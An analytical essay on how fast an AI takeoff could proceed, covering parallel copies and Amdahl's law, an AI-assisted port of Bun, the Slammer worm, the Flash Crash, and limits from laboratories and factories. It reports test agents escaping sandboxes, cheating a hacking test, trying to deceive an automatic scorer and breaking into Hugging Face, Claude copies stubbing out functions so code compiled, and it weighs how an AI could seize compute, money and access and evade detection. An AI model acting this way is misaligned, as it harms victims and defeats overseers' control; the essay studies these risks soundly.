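Claude Opus 5 can write a long novel's worth of words in an hour, but word count is only a rough guide to how much it can think. People do most of their thinking without writing it down, and a model may need many words to reach a simple conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score on its main index, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. At Opus 5's speed, generating those tokens would take about 9 minutes and 25 minutes, respectively.

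Output speed also doesn't include the wait before a model begins to answer. Artificial Analysis measured this wait at 0.94 seconds for the older Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's own service. At that delay, a copy that needs each answer before it can send the next request could make at most about 3,800 requests in an hour, however short the answers were.

Increasing serial speed is expensive. A developer can split a model across more chips, but the chips then have to exchange results for every token, and Epoch AI identifies the delay in sending this data as a critical bottleneck. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for a mode of GPT-5.5 that is only 1.5 times as fast, according to *OpenAI’s Latest Model GPT-5.5 Tops Leaderboards*. The more powerful Pro version of that model reasons in parallel instead.

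Parallel work is easier to expand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates demand for AI output at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, with high uncertainty. Producing that much text would take 4 million to 76 million copies of Claude Opus 5 running at once. Many of the models in use are probably smaller than Opus 5, and any one AI would control only part of the hardware, but a million copies is plausible.

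### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a task gets when many processors share it. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *N* copies divide the rest evenly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose that one copy of an AI would need 1,000 hours to work out a plan, and that 10 per cent of this work must be done in sequence. A million copies could finish the other 900 hours of work in about three seconds, but the sequential part would still take 100 hours, so the overall speed-up would be just under 10. A thousand copies would be almost as fast, with a speed-up of 9.9.

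If each copy also thinks 100 times as fast, the sequential part takes one hour and the total speed-up is almost 1,000. But if 10 of the 100 sequential hours are spent waiting for a person to reply or a program to finish, those 10 hours remain, and the plan takes almost 11 hours. The table shows how long the same 1,000-hour plan would take a million copies in different cases.

| Share that must happen in sequence | Ordinary speed | 100 times the serial speed | 100 times the serial speed, with 10 hours of waiting |
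|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 hours | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| 10% | 100 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| 1% | 10 hours | 6 minutes | 10 hours |

The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often take on larger tasks instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An AI could likewise use extra copies of itself to compare thousands of plans, look for flaws in the best ones and prepare for things going wrong. It would have a better plan after an hour, even if the extra copies couldn't produce a plan sooner.

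### The novelty bottleneck

How much of a task must happen in sequence depends on the task. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that new insights have to come one after another, because each depends on understanding the results of the last. (Claude Opus 4.6 helped to formalise the model and draft the paper, and wrote the code for its simulations.)

Liang's model describes a person who directs AI agents through a task made up of *E* decisions. A share *ν* (nu) of these decisions is novel, meaning that the agents can't predict what the person wants and have to be told. The person also has to check the results, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the effort that these three jobs take per decision, then:

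human effort = (*ν* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) × *E*

Better agents make each of these terms smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. This changes only if all four terms fall to zero, when the agents no longer need the person. Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is essentially bookkeeping, because the model assumes it from the start. It rests on five assumptions:

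- Each decision needs its own instruction. If one instruction can settle many decisions, the person has to do much less.
- Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant. If agents can often guess correctly, effort falls but still grows in proportion to the task.
- Somebody has to inspect the results. Automatic tests and mathematical proofs can take over much of this work.
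- People decide what the goal is. An AI that pursues its own goals needs no instructions, and Liang places this case outside the model.
- Agents do not learn during a task. If they did, fewer decisions would be novel as the work went on. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

A takeoff in days would violate the fourth assumption, because people could not direct the work at that speed. Liang tries to extend the argument to self-improving AI by counting the AI's own sequential thinking instead of human effort. But the equation shows only that people have to supply what the agents can't guess, not that an AI must have its new ideas one at a time. Copies could pursue thousands of ideas at once, as separate laboratories do now, and share the ones that work.

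Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so part of research must be done in order, but nobody has measured how large that part is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Liang explains this by assuming that about 10 per cent of scientific work is sequential insight, which limits the speed-up to tenfold. If the true share were 1 per cent, the limit would be a hundredfold.

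The best reply to the novelty bottleneck is that insights do have to come one after another, but a faster-thinking AI could get through them sooner. Liang makes this reply too, noting that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a researcher could get through a year of successive insights in a few days. Ten years of insights would take about five weeks, and running more copies of the AI would not shorten that.

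The bottleneck also matters much less for plans that need no new insight. Liang considers applying existing knowledge mostly routine, and warns that AI could be extremely effective at it while adding little to science. An AI could therefore put together a plan from familiar steps much faster than a plan that relied on an undiscovered technology.

Errors also accumulate over long plans. If each step is 99 per cent reliable and failures are independent, a 100-step plan succeeds 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent reliability per step, it succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time. A faster AI can take more steps in an hour, but it also has to check more of them, and some kinds of work are much easier to check than others.

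### Eleven days to port Bun

One large software project shows how much AI agents can get done together when their work is easy to check. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. The translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. But Willison independently found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, a widely used Anthropic product that runs on Bun.

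Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three files. His first attempt at all 1,448 files went wrong after about two minutes because the copies of Claude were undoing each other's changes. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this kind of coordination problem. Once he had fixed the problem, the copies added about 760,000 lines in nine hours on 4 May, according to his log. The finished port has about a million lines.

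None of this code worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the whole writing stage at about two days, and the next stage, fixing errors that prevented the code from compiling, at about 12 hours. Sumner counted about 16,000 of these errors. Most of the remaining eight days went into getting the program to start, passing its tests on six kinds of computer and cleaning up the code. If the writing had taken no time, the port would still have taken about nine days.

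Some of that time was spent waiting. One slow search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes because Sumner had forgotten to raise a default speed limit. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and some tests took more than a minute each. Sumner does not say how much of the eight days went into waiting and how much into finding and fixing mistakes.

Writing speed was probably not the main limit. The port took 690 million output tokens. At the speed of Claude Opus 5, one copy would need 151 days to write that many, but 64 copies writing without a break would need only about two and a half days. About 3,600 copies could do it in an hour, and their output would be a tiny fraction of the AI output people already use. They still could not have ported Bun in an hour, because they would have had to see the results of each round of tests before they could fix the failures.

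Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so there was little to invent. Its test suite did not depend on the programming language and made more than a million separate checks. The compiler listed errors precisely, so Sumner could divide them among many copies. A failed attempt wasted little more than computing time.

Even so, the copies sometimes solved the wrong problem. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones, which removed the errors without making the program work. He changed the instructions, and the copies stopped doing this within a few hours. The finished port also introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed. In one case, code that a feature needed was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs, so the feature worked during development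 but failed for users.

### What a fast mind could learn from little data

Most plans for acting in the world can't be tested against a million ready-made checks. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* argues that a sufficiently fast and intelligent mind would need much less evidence than people expect. In the story, humans receive images from another universe, encoded in flickering stars, and have ten years to study each one. They work out much of that universe's physics from a handful of images. They also realise that the senders are very slow and not very bright, and are using the images to try to teach them the word "rock".

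The humans then learn to manipulate the senders, gain access to their computer network and persuade someone to mix chemicals that start to build tiny machines. Only three days have passed for the senders since they began speaking to the humans, but half a billion years have passed for the humans. The senders stand for us, and the humans stand for an AI running on our computers.

Yudkowsky bases the argument on information theory. One bit of data can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At that rate, 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one possibility from a million, and people learn far less from their data than this limit allows. In his best-known example, a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

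The story also assumes that the humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, which gives them half a billion years in three of the senders' days, or nearly 7 million years in an hour. A mind 100 times as fast as ours would get about four days out of an hour. Even the speed difference between processors and neurons that Yudkowsky cited in *Hard Takeoff* is about 3,000 times smaller than the story's.

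A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal has objected that a few frames don't contain the necessary information, however long one studies them. The gravity between two apples half a metre apart would move each by only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, which is too little for a webcam to detect, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times as hard. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance and shield it from the wind. Distinguishing general relativity from Newton's theory took precise observations of Mercury and of starlight passing near the sun.

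titotal illustrates the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that includes neither theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, not that it would be sure of it. A powerful mind may well think of the right theory from very little evidence. But to act on the theory, it needs to know the theory is right, and titotal's objection is much stronger on this point.

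titotal also accepts that a real AI would have far more to work with than two pictures. It could start from centuries of published measurements, and might find conclusions in them that people had missed. This greatly narrows the objection, but it leaves facts that nobody has recorded, such as how an untested molecule behaves in a laboratory, how a particular person will react to a message, or whether an engineer has forgotten to change a disk setting. If a plan depends on 20 independent guesses of this kind and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, they are all right only 12 per cent of the time.

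An AI with many copies could prepare for wrong guesses. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, so a million copies could each plan for one combination. The AI would still have to find out which combination was real, and that would take at least as long as the slowest measurement.

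## Steps that run through computer networks

Computers on a network can respond to each other in a fraction of a second, so an AI would spend less time waiting on a network than in a laboratory or factory. In 2003 and 2010, large effects spread through networks within minutes without modern AI. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) broke into a company's systems over several days.

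### Slammer: ten minutes

Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help), began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. The number of machines infected by Code Red, an earlier worm, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

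A worm that picks its targets at random spreads along a logistic curve. If *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the number of vulnerable ones and *r* is the initial growth rate, then:

d*I*/d*t* = *rI*(1 − *I*/*N*)

At first *I*/*N* is close to zero, so growth is exponential. As *I* gets closer to *N*, more and more copies go to machines that already have the worm, and growth slows to a stop. Starting from one machine, the number infected after time *t* is:

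*I* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)e^(−*rt*))

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds makes *r* about 0.082 per second. The table shows what the equation predicts for 75,000 vulnerable machines.

| Time since the start | Machines infected | Share of the total | Growth over the next 8.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 133 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 90 seconds | 1,500 | 2% | 96% |
| 120 seconds | 14,400 | 19% | 68% |
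| 150 seconds | 54,900 | 73% | 15% |
| 180 seconds | 72,700 | 97% | 2% |

Almost nothing seems to happen for the first minute and a half, and then most of the infections come within a minute. The number of targets has little effect on the total time, because infecting a thousand times as many machines would take only ten more doublings, or another 85 seconds.

The real worm spread more slowly than this. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the curve fits extremely well until the copies used up the available bandwidth and interfered with each other. Slammer reached its full rate of 55 million attempts per second after about three minutes, and its growth then slowed.

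Network staff responded quickly by ordinary standards. Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but it had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before then. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond to such fast threats and that defences would have to be automatic. They also thought that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack.

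Slammer spread quickly partly because its task was simple. Every machine it infected had the same weakness, so the worm never had to adapt to a new obstacle. A researcher had discovered the weakness six months earlier, and Microsoft had already released a patch. The worm used infected machines only to send out more copies of itself. The resulting traffic disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights, but nobody gained control of a bank or an airline.

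### The Flash Crash: 36 minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. According to US market regulators' timeline, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund group started an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The contracts were tied to the S&P 500 share index and worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

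By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. The broad market fell by 5 or 6 per cent in the last four and a half minutes of this period. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the contract was back near its earlier level.

The crash shows that automated trading can move a very large market within minutes, but not that a trader could hold prices at the new level. The selling program followed a fixed rule that did not depend on prices. Its effect was temporary because buyers returned once the market steadied.

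The exchange had set up its safeguard in advance, so the safeguard could act much faster than any person. Slammer's victims had no such automatic defence. A fast AI would therefore have a large advantage over people who have to notice and discuss a problem, but a smaller one over defences that run at machine speed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work in isolated environments without internet access. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them pass the test.

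The table combines times from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. All times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent posts the first message on a board that the agents then use to cooperate |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
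| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives out internal data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
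| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

At OpenAI's offices, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or about one every six seconds on average. OpenAI supplied the data for these counts, and the investigators had to reconstruct the message times.

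The agents organised themselves quickly. More than 50 had found the board within a few hours of the first message. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had worked out a universal way to cheat on the test. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face early on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon, nearly every agent using the board was involved.

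Unlike Slammer, the agents had to adapt to differences between the systems they entered, which made them much slower. OpenAI found that they ran commands on only 41 of Hugging Face's servers, whereas Slammer infected 75,000 machines in minutes. But the agents gained deeper access, with administrator-level control over whole groups of machines. Based on an OpenAI talk, Willison (2026) wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they went from a first foothold on one server to control of several such groups in under 13 hours.

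### How long the attack really took

The thirteen hours cover only one stage. By Hugging Face's count, the agents were active for about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. In OpenAI's timeline, an agent first tried to get around the internet restrictions on 8 May and failed, and others succeeded on 26 May. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents had access to the internet and an earlier message board. The agents got into Hugging Face 64 days after the first failed attempt.

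The work was also less hectic than the number of agents suggests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the number of actions recorded each day.

| Day | Actions | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 20 seconds, counting from 02:28 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
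| 13 July | 1,130 | not known, because access ended that day |

One action every 11 seconds is too fast for one person, but a large team could manage it. The log covers only what Hugging Face recovered, and the agents did a lot of work elsewhere. Even so, the agents were probably limited by having to find a way in, see what worked and tell each other about it, rather than by how fast they could send commands. Wijk and colleagues also found duplicated work and conflicts between agents. Sumner had similar trouble when his copies of Claude undid each other's changes.

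The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them if they had cheated. They spent days, and much of their effort, looking for ways to deceive it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. They exchanged thousands of messages a day but did not correct the mistake, because none of them could see how the scorer worked.

The attack had also begun to weaken before Hugging Face ended it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs were over, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified. A system that could keep running and had a clear target might have got further in the same time.

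### Detection, response and attribution

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on about 11 July, the day the agents entered its main systems. Hugging Face's own post, published on a Thursday, says only that it detected the attack "earlier this week", which would be a day or two after 11 July. Either way, the company noticed fairly soon, but the agents had already gained most of their access.

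OpenAI took longer, although the agents were running on its own computers. Its decisive alert came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet and more than eight days after they entered Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime agents continued to extend their access to OpenAI's systems. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned exercise.

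OpenAI had received an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. The staff on duty traced it to agents in the same hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The tool worked, but people had to decide what the alert meant, and agents in a hacking test are expected to behave suspiciously. Stopping the test that day might have prevented the attack two weeks later.

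Nobody learned who was responsible until nine days after the break-in, and luck played a part. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the newly disclosed attack affected OpenAI. On 20 July, after its internal investigation found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them.

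These delays could get shorter. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and estimates that this took hours instead of days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Because the attack took place over a weekend, Hugging Face has also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

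The nine days are probably the most important number in this incident for judging whether a takeoff could happen in days. An AI that carried out its plan within a week could finish before anyone knew which system to switch off. But Hugging Face did not need to know who the attacker was to cut off its access, which it did in about two days.

### A 32-step test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated network that allows a cleaner comparison between people and AI. Taking over the fictional company on this network requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours, an average of about 37 minutes per step. To finish in an hour, an AI would have to average less than two minutes per step.

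OpenAI (2026) cites AISI's tests as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long, complicated operations. The 20 hours are human time, and a model that can finish all the steps might still do so very slowly, for example by trying a thousand ideas before finding one that works.

As a rough guide, if a person can take over a small company network in 20 working hours, an AI of similar skill that thinks ten times as fast would need about two hours, plus any time spent waiting for the computers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents targeted a real company. They spent three days looking for a way in, then needed up to 13 hours for one stage.

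### Could an AI get wide computer access in days?

People who expect a fast takeoff often assume that a superintelligence could quickly obtain large amounts of money and computing power. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that suddenly gains ten thousand times as much hardware depends on this assumption. An AI needs different kinds of access for different purposes, and some kinds are much easier to get than others.

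The Slammer worm of 2003 showed that an attacker can gain access to tens of thousands of machines in minutes if the machines share a weakness the attacker already knows about. Finding such a weakness takes longer, but an AI could do that before making any visible move. The part of its plan that defenders could see might then last only minutes.

Running a large AI on those machines is much harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 2.5 billion times as much as one of Slammer's packets. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 2.2 hours. If every copy sent itself to one new machine at a time, reaching about 65,000 machines would take 16 rounds, or roughly a day and a half. At a tenth of that speed, all 16 rounds would take 15 days. Smaller models and better ways of distributing files could shorten these times a lot. Transfer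 time is therefore an obstacle to a takeoff in hours, but not to one in weeks.

Most of the machines would also be of little use. An ordinary office computer cannot run a model of this size, so an AI that controlled only such machines could use them to store files and send messages but would gain hardly any extra ability to think. Large numbers of suitable chips are concentrated in data centres whose owners monitor them closely and already use them for other work.

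There may not be enough of these chips. An AI that started with 1,000 H100s would need 10 million for a ten-thousandfold increase, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 million for the five leading developers combined. A hundredfold increase, to 100,000, is conceivable within days if the AI could rent unused chips or take over a single large site unnoticed. Beyond that, the AI would have to wait for somebody to build more chips.

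### Could it get large sums of money in days?

Trading is very fast. The fund group in the Flash Crash sold $1.9 billion worth of contracts in 13 minutes. But it already owned a large portfolio, which the sale was meant to protect against losses. An AI with little money would first have to earn, borrow or steal some.

Suppose an AI tries to turn $1,000 into $1 billion, which takes 20 doublings. To get there in a week, it would have to double its money every 8.4 hours without a serious loss. Settlement, the exchange of money and shares after a trade, could slow this down, because most US share trades settle on the next business day. If the AI had to wait for each trade to settle before using the proceeds, 20 doublings would take four weeks. An AI that started with $100 million would need only four doublings, or four business days.

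An AI would not always have to wait one business day for a transaction to settle, because it could choose the fastest route available. Instant bank payments arrive within seconds and cryptocurrency transfers usually within an hour, and both work at weekends. Traders can also use borrowed money instead of waiting for settlement.

The need for someone to trade with is harder to avoid. In the days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, the traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, worth about $330 million. At the worst moment of the crash, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. Anyone who trades in large amounts moves the price against themselves, and forecasting the market better doesn't create more buyers.

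People can also undo a financial gain afterwards. During the Flash Crash, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had been minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled such trades. Banks can freeze an account or refuse to release a suspicious payment. These defences work even if nobody reacts until the next day, but they don't work for information, because nobody can take back a secret that an AI has already read.

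An AI far better than people at trading or fraud therefore seems well able to get a few million dollars within days, especially if it spreads the activity over many accounts. Getting billions would require a large starting sum or a theft so big that the owners would probably notice it quickly.

### How long it could keep them

Wide access is also harder to hide than narrow access. Suppose an AI breaks into 1,000 organisations and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of noticing. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one organisation notices on the first day is more than 99.99 per cent. With ten organisations, it is just under 10 per cent.

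Noticing something is only the first step, though, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June showed. The organisation then has to take it seriously, work out what is happening and warn others. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at hiding than the July agents, which left thousands of messages on a board that OpenAI's staff could read. Those agents were concerned with deceiving an automatic scorer, not people, so the incident is weak evidence about how soon defenders would catch an AI that was deliberately avoiding them.

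The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of how defenders respond once they discover an intrusion. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. The agents had been inside Hugging Face's main systems for about two days. An AI could do a lot in two days if everything it needed was on the network, but if it had to wait a month for a factory, it would need to keep its access or manage without it for the rest of that time.

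## Steps in the physical world: laboratories, molecular machines and factories

Many decisive plans would eventually require making something physical, such as a drug, a machine or a new chip. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra argues that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about how fast AI could advance physical technology. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating its own research, and then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same change takes years because AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

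### A plan that takes about a week

Yudkowsky gave the best-known estimate at the short end in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the chapter in which he also discussed the Chicago reactor. He sketched how an AI with only an internet connection might acquire molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things with atomic precision. In general terms, the plan goes like this:

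1. The AI designs proteins that will assemble themselves into a simple machine.
2. It orders them from commercial laboratories over the internet.
3. Somebody receives the deliveries and puts them together, without necessarily knowing what they are for.
4. The resulting machine follows the AI's instructions and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still, until the AI has mature nanotechnology.

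Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week, counting from when a fast AI could first solve the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The laboratories were the slow step, and he noted that some advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. If delivery takes another day, three days remain for the design work and all the later machines. The AI in his example thinks a million times as fast as a person, so it would experience the week as more than 19,000 years. He stressed that this was only the plan he could think of, and that an AI with that much time might find a quicker one.

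Yudkowsky restated the plan in 2022 without a timetable. *Contra EY*, a reply written a week later, quotes the passage. In this version, the first machines build tiny self-copying ones that run on sunlight and take their materials from the air. These spread around the world and kill everybody at the same moment. He called it a "lower-bound model", meaning that he expects a real superintelligence to do at least this well. If he is right, showing that this plan would fail does not show that such an AI is safe. But anyone who claims that a physical plan could take a week needs at least one plan whose steps fit into a week, so we should check whether the steps in this one do.

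Laboratories already make complicated molecules to order, and people often do jobs for strangers online. Critics have mostly questioned whether an AI's designs would work without testing, whether molecular machines are possible, and whether they could multiply fast enough.

### Designs that work first time

*Contra EY* divides the plan into engineering stages. The AI has to design the parts of its first factory, adapt them to what commercial laboratories can make, design the self-copying machines, and carry out the plan. The essay's main objection is that the AI would have to get all this right without the trial and error that human inventors need.

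Its evidence is historical. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Apollo 8 went from proposal to flight in 134 days, but these teams were improving on decades of earlier work. Technologies with little earlier work to build on took much longer. The Wright brothers needed four years to build an aeroplane that flew, and 23 more years passed before anyone mass-produced one. Practical LED lighting took at least 30 years. According to the essay, an AI would need at least 30 years before robots could replace people in its supply chain, even though it would be far more intelligent than people and would never need to rest, because until then people would have to do its experiments.

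These figures are weak evidence about how long the work itself must take. The essay counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but the first test came only about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Much of the time in such histories passed before anyone had the idea, or while people could not raise the money or were working on something else. An AI could avoid most of those delays, but it would still have to wait for experiments.

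The length of the plan therefore depends on how many rounds of experiments the AI needs. If each round requires 72 hours of laboratory work and a day for delivery, one round takes four days, ten take 40 days, and a hundred take more than a year, however fast the AI thinks between rounds.

An AI could reduce the number of rounds by trying many designs at once. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of working, and the chances are independent, 300 designs give a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. But designs that share a mistaken assumption would fail together, and a mistake that only becomes visible at a later stage would still require another round. The AI could also choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, as careful engineers do, even if others might perform better.

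Simulation might also substitute for experiments. *Contra EY* replies that a computer would have to be able to reproduce the relevant physics efficiently. Efficiency is the harder condition for molecules, because calculating exactly how electrons behave quickly becomes impractical as the number of atoms grows. Chemists use approximations, which work well for some questions and badly for others. A superintelligence would presumably find better ones, but it would have to know where it could trust them.

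William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up some fields much more than others for this reason. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they predict a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, with the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. They expect smaller gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a technology that would have taken people 30 years would take three.

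### What AlphaFold settled

Yudkowsky was right that solving protein folding would not take a supercomputer the size of a planet. When he first described his plan, critics asked how even a superintelligence could do it without one. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements, and it ran on ordinary hardware. Yudkowsky remarked in 2022 that he had heard the objection less often since then.

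AlphaFold 2 learned to predict these shapes from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, rather than working them out from the laws of physics alone. Its success is good evidence that an AI can find patterns in existing data that people have missed, but much weaker evidence that an AI can solve problems for which nobody has collected the data.

*Contra EY* also pointed out that AlphaFold 2 predicted a single stable shape for each protein, whereas real proteins move and change shape with their surroundings. The program could not handle groups of proteins, or the metals and other small molecules that many proteins need to function. Later programs have weakened this objection. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with many other kinds of molecules. Researchers can also design new proteins by computer,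 and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Designers still usually have to make and test a batch of candidates, because only some behave as intended.

A working machine is harder to design than a single protein because its parts have to assemble and move correctly, and keep working when something goes wrong. *Contra EY* predicts that getting from proteins to such machines will take decades of laboratory work, but progress since 2022 makes that look too pessimistic. The evidence so far doesn't support Yudkowsky's one-week timeline either. AlphaFold could largely predict protein shapes by 2020, and nanotechnology did not follow within a week, though AlphaFold was not the fast general intelligence he had in mind.

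### The COVID-19 vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is probably the best real example of a molecular design that worked the first time. The steps after the design still took a long time, even though governments and companies were in an extraordinary hurry.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 | |
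| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | 2 | design |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the first batch for testing in people | 44 | manufacture and quality checks |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 | permission and preparation |
| 27 July | The large trial begins | 198 | early trials, permission and recruitment |
| 30 November | Moderna reports final results and applies for authorisation | 324 | immune response and waiting for infections |
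| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 342 | permission |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The regulators' final review took 18 days, and finding out whether the vaccine was safe and worked took much longer. Yudkowsky was therefore only partly right when he blamed bureaucracy for the rest of the time in his debate with Christiano about takeoff.

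Part of that time was biological. Volunteers in the large trial received two doses four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, so no infection in a volunteer's first six weeks counted. The researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease, and the final analysis rested on 196 cases among about 30,000 people. They could have shortened this wait by deliberately infecting volunteers, so part of it also depended on what they were permitted to do.

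Design took two days, making and checking the first batch took 42, and the volunteers' bodies needed at least 42. These add up to 86 days, about a quarter of the total. The other 256 days went into paperwork, recruitment, smaller trials and waiting for infections, and it is hard to tell how much of that time was due to biology and how much to getting permission. If an AI had cut manufacture to a week and eliminated every other delay it could, it would still have needed about seven weeks to find out whether two doses protected people.

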